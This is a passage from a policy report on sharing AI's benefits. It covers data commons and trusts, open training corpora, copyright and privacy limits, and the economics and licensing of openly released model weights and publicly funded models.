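Wiaterek and Snoeij ask whether benefit sharing reduces imbalances of power, which is a stricter test than whether the benefits are delivered. They write that benefit sharing has had mixed results historically and has rarely reduced these imbalances. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have provided genetic resources to researchers in richer countries, but have usually not received the resulting products, such as pandemic vaccines, in return. The United Nations has called for space exploration that benefits everyone, but most countries still depend on the technology and politics of a few major powers. The article is a short commentary that does not count cases, so "rarely" is a judgement, but the cases in this section mostly support it.

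COVAX saved many lives but left the recipients almost as dependent on foreign manufacturers as before, so it served health much better than self-determination. Weather exchange is a harder case for the two critics. A forecaster in Malawi can use global forecasts from Europe and the United States that her own service could never afford to produce, and no supplier has much reason to cut her off. She still has little influence over how those forecasts are made, and her country may lack the radar to improve on them.

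Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to be shared unequally because governments treat it as a matter of national security; there are no shared rules on access or intellectual property; private companies lead the field and see little profit in poorer markets; and many countries lack the education and infrastructure to use what they receive. Vaccine sharing faced obstacles similar to the last three. Weather data largely avoided them because weather services had agreed on common rules and private companies did not control the basic observations.

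They think poorer countries need a champion with bargaining power, and suggest India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand better terms in exchange for access to its users. Such power can be limited, though. In the vaccine dispute, India led more than 100 countries in asking for the waiver and won only a narrow version of it. Indonesia did better with a few vials of virus, because the WHO's laboratories could not get that strain elsewhere. A country with valuable data should therefore settle the terms before publishing it.

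## Shared pools of training data

Several countries, or several thousand people, can pool their data and agree on rules for it. A data commons is a pool in which the people who contribute data or depend on it hold the data for shared use and can change the rules.

Some people also use the word "commons" for data with no rules at all, such as a spreadsheet that a city council posts online and does not maintain. This data has users but no members, and nobody is responsible for correcting it. Garrido-Merchán traces the confusion to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders sharing a pasture open to anyone will ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found many in which a defined community had made its own rules and sustained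 the resource, in some cases for centuries.

Data trusts, data cooperatives and licensing markets also put conditions on data, but they differ in who sets them. In a trust, trustees manage the data for others and have a legal duty to act in their interests. Members own a cooperative, as customers own a credit union, and vote on what happens to their data. In a licensing market, each owner sells permission separately, so there is no pool.

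| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may use the data | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data with no rules | The publisher, once | Anyone | Nobody |
| Data commons | The members | Members, or anyone who keeps the rules | Usually nobody |
| Data trust | Trustees | Users whom the trustees approve | The beneficiaries, or a fund for them |
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Members and the cooperative's customers | Members |
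| Licensing market | Each owner | Buyers | The owner who sells |

Real institutions mix these forms. Volunteers run Wikipedia as a commons and publish its articles under an open licence, while its parent foundation sells large companies a more convenient feed of the same articles.

Ostrom found that long-lived commons tend to share eight features, which Garrido-Merchán uses to compare ways of governing AI resources. If three culture ministries pooled their speech recordings, the features might look like this:

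- **Clear boundaries:** the ministries define which recordings belong to the pool and who its members are.
- **Fair contributions:** members that take more also give more, in recordings, money or staff time.
- **A say in the rules:** the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- **Monitoring:** someone who answers to the members checks how users treat the recordings.
- **Graduated penalties:** a first offence brings a warning, and later ones bring loss of access.
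- **Cheap settlement of disputes:** members don't need a court for every quarrel.
- **Outside recognition:** national law accepts the pool's right to run itself.
- **Layers:** each language has its own committee within the larger pool.

Garrido-Merchán thinks a commons differs from a company or a regulator mainly because its members help make the rules. Penalties are the hardest feature of a physical commons, such as a pasture, to apply to files. A fishing community can ban a boat from its waters, but an expelled user keeps every file already downloaded. Withholding updates is a serious threat only where old data soon loses its value.

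### A public trust, step by step

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, worked out in detail how a trust could bargain with AI developers. One writer who withholds her articles has no influence, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a model. A national trust that controlled most of the useful data would have a great deal. It would work in four steps:

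1. The trust collects text and images from the web, within copyright and privacy law. It adds data that people choose to transfer from platforms such as email and social media, or that the government orders the platforms to transfer.
2. A board of trustees from different parts of society licenses the data to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models.
3. The royalties go to funds for the people who produce such data, for example as grants to artists. Canada already does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs.
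4. The trust checks that licensed developers have trained on its data and on nothing else.

Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year and pays a 1% royalty, so the trust receives $100 million. If the trust keeps $20 million for costs, the remaining $80 million pays for 4,000 grants of $20,000. The grants add to the pool indirectly, because recipients go on to write and draw works that the trust will collect the next year.

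For the checks in the fourth step, the trust first hides secret pairs in the data, each consisting of an input and a reply that only the trust knows. A model that has learned from the data should produce the reply when the trust types the input. This would show that the developer used the trust's data, but it might have used other data too. The developer therefore also gives the trust a series of versions of the model saved during training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust repeats the training between some of these versions and checks whether it gets nearly the same weights. Finally, the trust gives the developer's cloud company a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that the company can refuse to run a different model.

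Chan and colleagues concede that each check has gaps. They don't know whether any method of hiding pairs is hard to detect, reliable and harmless to the model all at once. Repeating only parts of the training is not formally guaranteed to catch a cheat, and the fingerprint is of little use if the developer runs the model on its own machines. Companies could also lobby the trustees, and a government that provides the funding could press them to approve a model for its intelligence services.

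A law could require developers to get the trust's permission. Without such a law, Chan and colleagues suggest a label like the Fair Trade mark, or an offer of data that developers could not legally get elsewhere. Such offers matter because developers have already collected years of web text and increasingly train on text written by other models, so a trust loses bargaining power the longer a government waits.

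The design is also national, with the United States and Britain as the likely hosts. An author in Ghana might have articles in a British trust but no claim on the British fund. An international version would have to divide the royalties among countries, which would bring back the kind of dispute that copying the data had avoided.

### What the open collections contain

Developers can already get free data without a trust. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. GPT-3, the 2020 model that set the pattern for later ones, was trained mostly on this archive. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl covered 2.14 billion pages, about 396 terabytes uncompressed. Vaughan (2025), in *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, reported 2.42 billion pages for the July 2025 crawl. The number of websites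 also fell, from 47.6 million to 40.2 million. More sites may be blocking crawlers, but crawl sizes also vary for other reasons, so two crawls don't establish a trend.

Most pages in Common Crawl have no open licence and still belong to whoever wrote them, even though the archive is freely available. Two newer collections try to include only text that anyone may reuse.

Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, has almost exactly 2 trillion tokens. It combines government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia and video transcripts, and most of it is in the public domain. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each. The paper *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the collection's sources with the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb, a collection drawn from Common Crawl, and found that less than 2% of the pages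 overlapped. It calls this the "open data paradox", meaning that much freely reusable text is hard to find online, often because it is in scanned PDF files. The researchers also trained two small models on the collection, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On three multilingual tests, these did about as well as other models of their size, though Google's Gemma 3 1B beat the larger one on all three.

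The Common Pile, built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and other institutions, holds about 8 terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accept only licences that allow use for any purpose, so they leave out work that cannot be used commercially. They also watch for "license laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under a licence they had no right to give. A Creative Commons mark on a web page often covers only one photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand. They criticise Common Corpus for relying on a catalogue of scientific papers with unreliable licence information and for not keeping a full licence record for every document.

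They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size, trained on as many tokens of unlicensed text, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs about subjects such as hobbies have an open licence. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to reuse the same mixture, repeating some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

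Libraries have begun to add their holdings to these pools. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative made a dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes, or 242 billion tokens, from the books that Google had scanned from the university's library since 2006. According to *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), unrestricted gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work. Although the books are in the public domain, the dataset's early-access terms allow users to share only outputs that could not replace the originals. The initiative and the Boston Public Library have since released a dataset from newspapers published between 1795 and 1930, which English (2026) put at more than 16 billion tokens in *Historical newspapers dataset released*.

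For languages with little text online, volunteers often have to create the data. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. The project has gathered more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 120 languages, which developers use to train speech recognition. African Next Voices, supported by the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 African languages. An earlier programme, the Lacuna Fund, paid for datasets on social problems in poorer countries. According to Open Future's 2024 policy brief for the G20, users downloaded these datasets more than 407,000 times.

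| Collection | Size | Terms | Trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, August 2026 | 2.14 billion pages | Free to download, but authors keep their rights | GPT-3 and many later models, on earlier crawls |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Public domain and open licences | PleIAs models, up to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, about 1 trillion tokens | Public domain and open licences | Comma, 7 billion parameters |
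| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | Public domain, with early-access conditions | Too small alone for a large language model |
| Common Voice | Over 30,000 hours | Public domain | Speech recognition models |

Langlais and colleagues put the training sets of well-documented models from 2025, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus, the Common Pile and Institutional Books together contain about 3.2 trillion tokens before removing overlap, and the first two certainly overlap. That total is less than a quarter of the low figure and about a tenth of the high one. Makers of the leading closed models rarely publish the size of their training data, so the gap with today's most advanced models may be wider. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus alone is enough only for small models.

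### What happened when data became free

Two studies of scientific data, neither about AI, suggest that access spreads benefits. The first uses images from Landsat, a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's land since 1972. In the 1980s the US government handed the sale of the images to a private company, which charged up to $4,400 per image and restricted how buyers could share them. The images became cheaper and easier to get in the 1990s and have been free since 2008.

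In *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (2020), Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan examined how lower costs and looser sharing rules affected research. They matched about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 places on Earth. Better access led to more and better research and helped scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to bring in new topics.

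The study measures publications, so it cannot show how much farmers or foresters gained. Computers and mapping software were also improving in those years, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of access. The US government had already paid for the satellites, so the study offers little evidence about who would produce data that nobody can sell.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the opposite case, in which a company restricted access. The private firm Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It sold access to them under contracts that limited redistribution until the public project had sequenced them too, which took up to two years. Williams compared more than 1,600 of these genes with genes that had been public from the start, and also followed individual genes as Celera's restrictions ended. Celera's genes had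 20 to 30% less later research and product development, such as genetic tests and published links to diseases.

Celera may have sequenced less promising genes, which would produce a similar gap, but Williams tested for this and her result held. Her study also doesn't establish whether competition from Celera made the public project finish sooner. In a later paper with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect on follow-up research. Patents disclose the sequence, whereas Celera's contracts restricted access to it. The harm may therefore come more from making data hard to get than from giving it an owner, which is a reason to set up pools with rules that keep access simple.

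### Whether a model contains copies of its training data

Copyright may limit what a pool can include, and judges disagree about whether it also restricts the models trained on that pool. In November 2025, two courts considered whether model weights contain copies of protected works.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in the Munich regional court over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in its weights was itself copying. German law allows copies for text and data mining, but the court ruled that this exception did not cover memorised works.

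A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a case between the photo agency Getty Images and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model's weights had never stored the photographs.

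The difference is partly due to the facts, since popular lyrics appear on thousands of websites and models memorise text that recurs in their training data. Higher courts could overturn both first-instance rulings. If the Munich court's view prevails, anyone who distributes weights with memorised lyrics may also be distributing the lyrics. A shared model could then be lawful in the UK but unlawful in Germany.

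Pool managers can restrict the pool to openly licensed text, though this makes it smaller, as the Common Pile shows. They can also remove duplicates, which reduces memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Many open licences require users to credit the author. This is easy when someone copies a dataset, but researchers are still working out how to trace a model's answer back to the documents behind it.

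### People who want their data back

Privacy law may require a pool to remove someone's records after others have copied them. Removing personal details before release can miss some of them. When PleIAs cleaned Common Corpus, Microsoft's standard tool recognised only 55 to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, and custom search patterns raised this to 85%. The team replaced the details it found with invented but realistic ones. That works for phone numbers, but a patient's account of a rare illness can identify her even if it contains no name or number. Health collections therefore tend to control access. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, admits only approved researchers.

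Publishers have also been withdrawing consent. Longpre and others, cited by Langlais and colleagues, found that in 2024 websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a cleaned selection of Common Crawl, and that about 5% was fully blocked. The best-maintained sources were the most likely to restrict access. The Swiss team behind Apertus responded by applying websites' current restrictions to older crawls, so if a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its pages from earlier data.

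Removing publishers' work from shared pools is fair to them, but it makes research harder to repeat. Anti-piracy complaints forced the removal of Books3, a collection of books used to train many models. The makers of LAION, a huge set of links to images, took it offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and restored it after removing what they could identify. Each removal was justified or at least lawful, but scientists who had used the old versions could no longer check their results against them.

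Some communities object to the idea that data should be open to everyone. The CARE principles, which Indigenous data experts published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They treat data about a people as something the people may govern together, not only as the property of the individuals who supplied it. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days. It built speech recognition for the Māori language and released its work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires permission for any use it does not already allow. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, written for African language data, users in developing countries get easier terms and others are expected to give something back.

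Such a licence does not meet the definition that the Common Pile uses, so the community's recordings stay out of the largest open pools. The community gives up some influence on general models in return for a say in what companies do with its language. A community that already has its own engineers, as Te Hiku Media does, loses less by refusing than one still waiting for somebody to build its first translation program.

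### Who gains most from free data

The computer scientist Nick Vincent raises a different objection in his Data Leverage Newsletter. He writes that free data may sometimes help non-profit or public projects less than private companies with more compute. Training the PleIAs model with 1.2 billion parameters took 23,040 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A university with eight of these chips would need 120 days to repeat that. A company with 1,000 could do it in about a day if the work divided perfectly, and then use the same free data to train thirty variations in the following month.

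Free Landsat data, by contrast, helped poorer institutions most, because using it took little computing. A geographer in Peru could study a few satellite images on an ordinary computer. Training a general language model takes thousands of times more computing, so extra training data mainly helps those who have that computing. By this reasoning, small, specific datasets should spread their benefits more widely than huge general ones. For example, a modest laboratory can use speech data in one language to adapt an existing model.

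Free data can also weaken other people's bargaining power. Vincent imagines a group of writers who form a collective and negotiate with an AI company. A generous research team then publishes a large set of textbooks on the same subjects, and the price of the writers' work falls to zero. He compares such accidents to strike-breaking. He still wants communities such as Wikipedia's to be free to choose openness, and doesn't conclude that people should stop publishing. He suggests a public list of what the commons contains, so that nobody spends money producing what is already free, and some pools open only to certain users, such as public laboratories. A restricted pool directly addresses the compute objection, provided that its members can stop copies from leaking.

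Creators who want to sell their data also face a legal obstacle. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) explains that no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free, and that American competition law discourages creators from bargaining together. It proposes a narrow exemption like the one Congress gave farmers' cooperatives in 1922. Contributors could then receive shares in the models they helped train, an idea Anthropic's leaders discussed in an internal memo in 2021. These measures would help organised creators in the United States, but a country that supplies only a small part of the training data would still have little to bargain with.

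### Using data without handing over copies

Jones and Tonetti described how owners hoard data because a buyer may become a competitor. Trask and Strahm want to overcome this hoarding in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. They estimate that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, more than a million times what the largest models have used. Much of that must be video, backups and machine logs of little use for training, so the ratio overstates how much useful data is available. But health records, sensor readings and company databases are clearly valuable, and few of them reach any shared pool.

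Their remedy, attribution-based control, is a pair of requirements for an AI system. Data owners must be able to decide which of its answers their data supports, and users must be able to decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. Suppose that ten hospitals want to build a diagnostic program:

1. Each hospital trains its own part of the model inside a protected area of a chip, which keeps the records encrypted everywhere else.
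2. The system links the ten parts without merging them, so that each one still belongs to its hospital.
3. A doctor sends an encrypted question and chooses, say, the seven hospitals whose patients most resemble hers.
4. The seven parts calculate an answer together, and each of those hospitals receives a payment.
5. A hospital that changes its mind switches off its part, and later answers no longer draw on it.

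Several existing techniques could keep the parts separate. One divides a model into specialised sections, and another leaves documents in the owner's database and looks them up when a question arrives. Trask and Strahm say that engineers have made each component work at scale but that nobody has yet combined them into a full system. They want the US government to pay for that work, as it paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They also claim that the extra computing is modest, comparable to the overhead of a secure web page. This is plausible for protected chips but not for calculating directly on encrypted data, which is still far slower than ordinary computing. Trask founded OpenMined, an organisation that develops such tools.

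| Obstacle | What attribution-based control would change |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Owners could permit use and be paid for it, but the system cannot tell whether they own the work |
| Privacy | Records would stay with their holder, though answers could still reveal something without further protection |
| Withdrawn consent | Owners could switch off their part |
| Community control | A community could refuse particular uses |
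| Unequal compute | Nothing, since every answer would still need chips |

The drawback of this control for governments is that they cannot keep their own copy of the data, as they could with a file. A country that queries a foreign hospital's part of a model can lose access overnight, just as a user of foreign cloud services can.

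## Openly released model weights and who pays for them

Free training data mainly helps those who can afford to train a model on it. Other countries need a finished model, and what they can do with it depends on how much of it the developer hands over. Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions in a local language. Its options grow as the developer provides more:

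| What the developer provides | Example | What the ministry can do | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application | ChatGPT | Let nurses type questions into the supplier's app | Change the assistant or keep the questions in the country |
| A paid interface (API) | GPT-6 Astra | Build its own app, which sends each question to the supplier | Carry on if the supplier cuts it off |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Meta's Llama 4 | Run the model on its own machines and train it further on local medical texts | Anything the licence forbids |
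| Weights under a permissive licence | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Also sell the adapted model or pass it on for any purpose | Find out what the model learned from |
| Weights, data and code | Switzerland's Apertus | Also check the training texts, add missing ones and repeat the training | Train without a great many chips |

The ministry gains the most control when it moves from an API to downloaded weights, because no supplier can switch them off. It can also adapt its copy to the national treatment guidelines without sending patient records abroad. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, users choose open models for this kind of control, for privacy, and because they can audit and modify them, and low cost explains much of the recent growth.

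Calling a model "open" hides these differences. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues for judging openness component by component. It lists eight: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less transparent, accessible to outsiders and open to their contributions.

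A recipient that looks only at the weights may miss what it needs. The ministry may need the training data to find out why the assistant gives bad advice about malaria. An auditor who suspects that the developer hid a safety problem may need the test records more than the weights or the training data. Nobel and colleagues add that treating openness as all or nothing makes an outright ban look like a natural policy, although a government could instead ask a developer to open one component and close another.

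Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the non-profit behind Firefox, examined sixteen notable releases. None included the data recipe, a description of the training data that would help others repeat the work.

### The models on offer at the end of 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. The largest has 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American open models had fewer than 130 billion in most months of 2026. These figures come from 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item on data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. More than 80% of the Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences.

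Open-weight models from American companies include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Amazon's Ergo and the Inkling 2 models from the start-up Thinking Machines. In Europe, the French company Mistral is the main commercial supplier, and Apertus is the most prominent public model.

Analysts often measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a new open-weight model. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

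In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models since January had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

Newer estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are in the same range. Hugging Face's November 2026 report puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found lags of two to six months for most major releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, came out only 64 days after a closed model with the same score. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

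It is less clear whether the gap is closing. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to two to three and a half months in June 2026, whereas the two Epoch AI estimates rose slightly. The analyses use different tests and periods. A short lag is also weak evidence that open models are close to the very best model, because the closed model they have just matched may no longer lead.

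The gap also depends heavily on the task:

| Test | Open-weight model | Leading or comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka's tracker, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 |
| Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, late November | Kimi K3: 1488 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1527 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69% | Best model: 74% |
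| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |

The Arena scores come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means users would prefer Kimi K3 in about 44% of direct comparisons with the leader. In DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, while the closed Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41 for almost the same success rate. But most open models scored below 10% on the science test, so a university that wants an AI research assistant would gain much less from free weights than a software company would. Developers can also tune models to well-known public tests, and comparisons on private tests have sometimes found a longer lag.

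### Who uses them in poorer countries

Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. This shows that a useful model need not be near the frontier. Companies in middle-income countries also build on foreign weights, without paying to train the original models. The Indian start-up Sarvam adapted a Mistral model to Indian languages, and two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, built their Sahabat-AI models on weights from Google and Meta.

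These cases show that adaptation is possible but not how many people benefit. Download counts don't measure that either, since one engineer may download a model many times and one download may serve a whole hospital. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Much of that use was probably of the free chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's own machines, so the estimate is better evidence of demand for cheap AI than of countries running models themselves.

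Open models are also more popular with programmers than with the general public. In the week to 3 December, models from Chinese laboratories produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, and those from American laboratories produced 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Yet American models received more than 90% of visits to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025.

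### Why companies give expensive models away

A company may release a model to sell something that goes with it. Suppose a chip maker spends $100 million on a model, and customers who want to run it buy an extra $400 million of chips. If half of that is profit, the company earns $200 million, which more than covers the cost of the model. 钛媒体 reports that Nvidia and AMD, which both sell chips, released more new open models in 2026 than any other American company. Cloud companies can earn money the same way by renting out machines to run the models. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, agrees that open models may bring in this business but told CNBC that lasting revenue from them remains uncertain.

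Free weights can also hurt a competitor. In a test of web-page design, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. A company that earns its money by selling access to models has to respond with lower prices or a better model, while one that earns its money from advertising or chips loses much less when the price of AI falls.

Companies also release model weights to attract developers. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网, and some of these developers will later rent Alibaba's cloud services or apply for jobs there. For a new company without customers, a good free model may be the cheapest way to get noticed.

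Governments encourage releases too. Chinese policy supports open-source AI, which also serves the country's diplomacy, and the American *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 urged the government to create a favourable environment for open models. Official approval costs a government little, but it may not persuade a company that has lost its other reasons to release weights.

### Why they may stop

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a company restricts access to its AI system until the extra profit it makes today equals what it loses in future users, technology and reputation. It ignores the benefits to everyone else, so it always keeps its system more closed than would be best for society. Restricting access becomes more attractive as the company's technology becomes more valuable. On their index of how public a model is, OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The exact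 scores depend on the choice to weight crowding, access and wider effects equally, but the decline is hard to dispute.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version had the same score as a closed model released 71 days earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness suited the company because it did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, and expected other companies' work on Llama to make Meta's products cheaper and better.

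A year later, Nobel and colleagues note, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release the new model's weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch index, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released twelve days later, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 158.2. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the best open-weight model would have been about 3 points behind GPT-5.5 instead of almost 7.

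Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). The model has 30 billion parameters and the permissive Apache licence, and users had downloaded it 1.25 million times by the end of November. But Meta still charges for Muse Wonder, which ranked fourth on Arena. OpenAI made a similar choice a year earlier. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before launching GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on the Epoch index.

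Meta may have done this to recover rising costs, to stop competitors from building on its work, or to limit dangerous uses. Zuckerberg's remark supports the safety explanation, but companies have reason to prefer that explanation to a commercial one. Whatever the motive, a country that had planned around free access to Meta's best model would have lost that access within two years. It could still run the old Llama files, but Meta had no obligation to release newer ones.

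### When every state waits for another to pay

If companies stop releasing model weights, governments will have to pay for the models they want to share. Getting governments to contribute is harder for models than for a shared pool of chips, whose owners can shut out a state that paid nothing. Anyone can download an openly released model, including those who refused to help pay for it. Economists call someone who benefits without contributing a free rider.

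Suppose ten states each expect $30 million of benefit from a model that costs $100 million to train. The model is worth building because their combined benefit is $300 million, but no state will build it alone because it would lose $70 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead.

Suppose ten states plan to split the $100 million cost of an openly released model that is worth $30 million to each of them. If one leaves, the other nine pay about $11.1 million each and still gain $18.9 million, so they go on, and the state that left gets the full $30 million benefit without paying. Other states then have a reason to leave too. With four payers, each pays $25 million and gains only $5 million, while the other six states gain $30 million each. With three, each would pay $33.3 million, more than the model is worth to them, and the project would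 collapse. Every state would prefer to be one of the six that don't pay, so each has a reason to wait until others have committed, and the model may arrive years late or not at all.

### Ways to pay for a shared model

One state may still pay for everything if enough of the benefit goes only to that state. In the example, it would need more than $70 million of value that the other nine do not get, such as trained engineers, better service in its own languages or independence from foreign suppliers.

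French public bodies supported the training of BLOOM, which the research project BigScience released in July 2022, by providing computing time worth an estimated €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers from dozens of countries took part in the project. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. It gave researchers outside the large companies a model of GPT-3's size to examine. But newer models overtook it within about a year, and no public budget had been set aside to train an equally ambitious successor.

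The Swiss universities behind Apertus belong to a standing national programme, so they could go further and follow their first models with an improved version, Apertus 1.5. The Swiss public pays for this work, and a university in Senegal can use the models on the same terms as one in Zürich. Switzerland gets a system that it understands completely and engineers who know how to build another, which may matter more to it than a top ranking.

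A joint venture splits the cost among its members. They could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all ten join, so that a state that refuses gets nothing. This threat is weak because everyone knows the other nine would still gain by going ahead. CERN gives states a more reliable reason to join, because members' scientists and companies get jobs and contracts there. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for the languages of the European Union with a budget of €37.4 million, partly from EU funds. Only its members get the benefit of working on the models.

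Subscriptions give members the model first and everyone else later. If half of the model's value comes in the first year and outsiders wait a year, a state that stays out gains $15 million and one that joins gains $20 million, so joining is now the better choice. In practice, though, outsiders could spend that year using a company's free model that might be only a few months behind, and a single leak would end the waiting period for everyone.

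A developer receives a prize only after delivering a model that meets the agreed standard and publishing the weights. This protects governments from paying for a failure, but somebody still has to fund the prize, and a state that does not contribute can download the winning model too. Developers also need enough money to train the model before they know whether they will win.

Governments could buy out an existing model instead. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner lifelong pensions in return for their photographic process, and made it free for the world to use, although Daguerre had already patented it in England. A buyout would suit models that developers no longer sell, because the price should be low. It would do little for frontier models, because their owners would want far more than governments usually spend on such purchases.

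A levy can raise money every year. If AI companies in the ten states together earn $10 billion, a 1% charge would pay for one $100 million model annually. The Cali Fund's experience suggests that the charge should be compulsory in many countries, which brings back the problem of persuading states to join. Zhang and Zhang suggest subsidizing openness by giving public computing time or tax credits to developers whose models score well on their index. A government can offer these subsidies on its own, though it would be paying for benefits that go largely to foreigners.

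A joint venture that also trains its members' engineers looks like the most promising of these options for resources that several countries want but no company will supply. The case for one is weaker for general-purpose models while companies keep releasing good ones, because each government can use those without contributing.

### Licence limits and dependence on the maker

A free model's licence may restrict its use in ways that matter more than price. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use Llama 4, which hardly affects a health ministry. But the licence also gives no rights over the model to companies based in the European Union or people who live there, although they may use products that others build with it. BLOOM's licence forbids giving medical advice, among other uses, so the ministry could not lawfully use this publicly funded model for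 its nurses' assistant.

Nobody can easily check what a user does with a copy on a private machine, so such terms mainly bind users who care about the law, including most governments and hospitals. Careless or hostile users can ignore them.

The licence also determines whether the developer can withdraw permission. Under the Apache licence, users can keep using and changing a released version permanently as long as they follow its terms. More restrictive licences usually end if the user breaks a condition. In either case, the developer can release the next version under different terms or not publish it at all.

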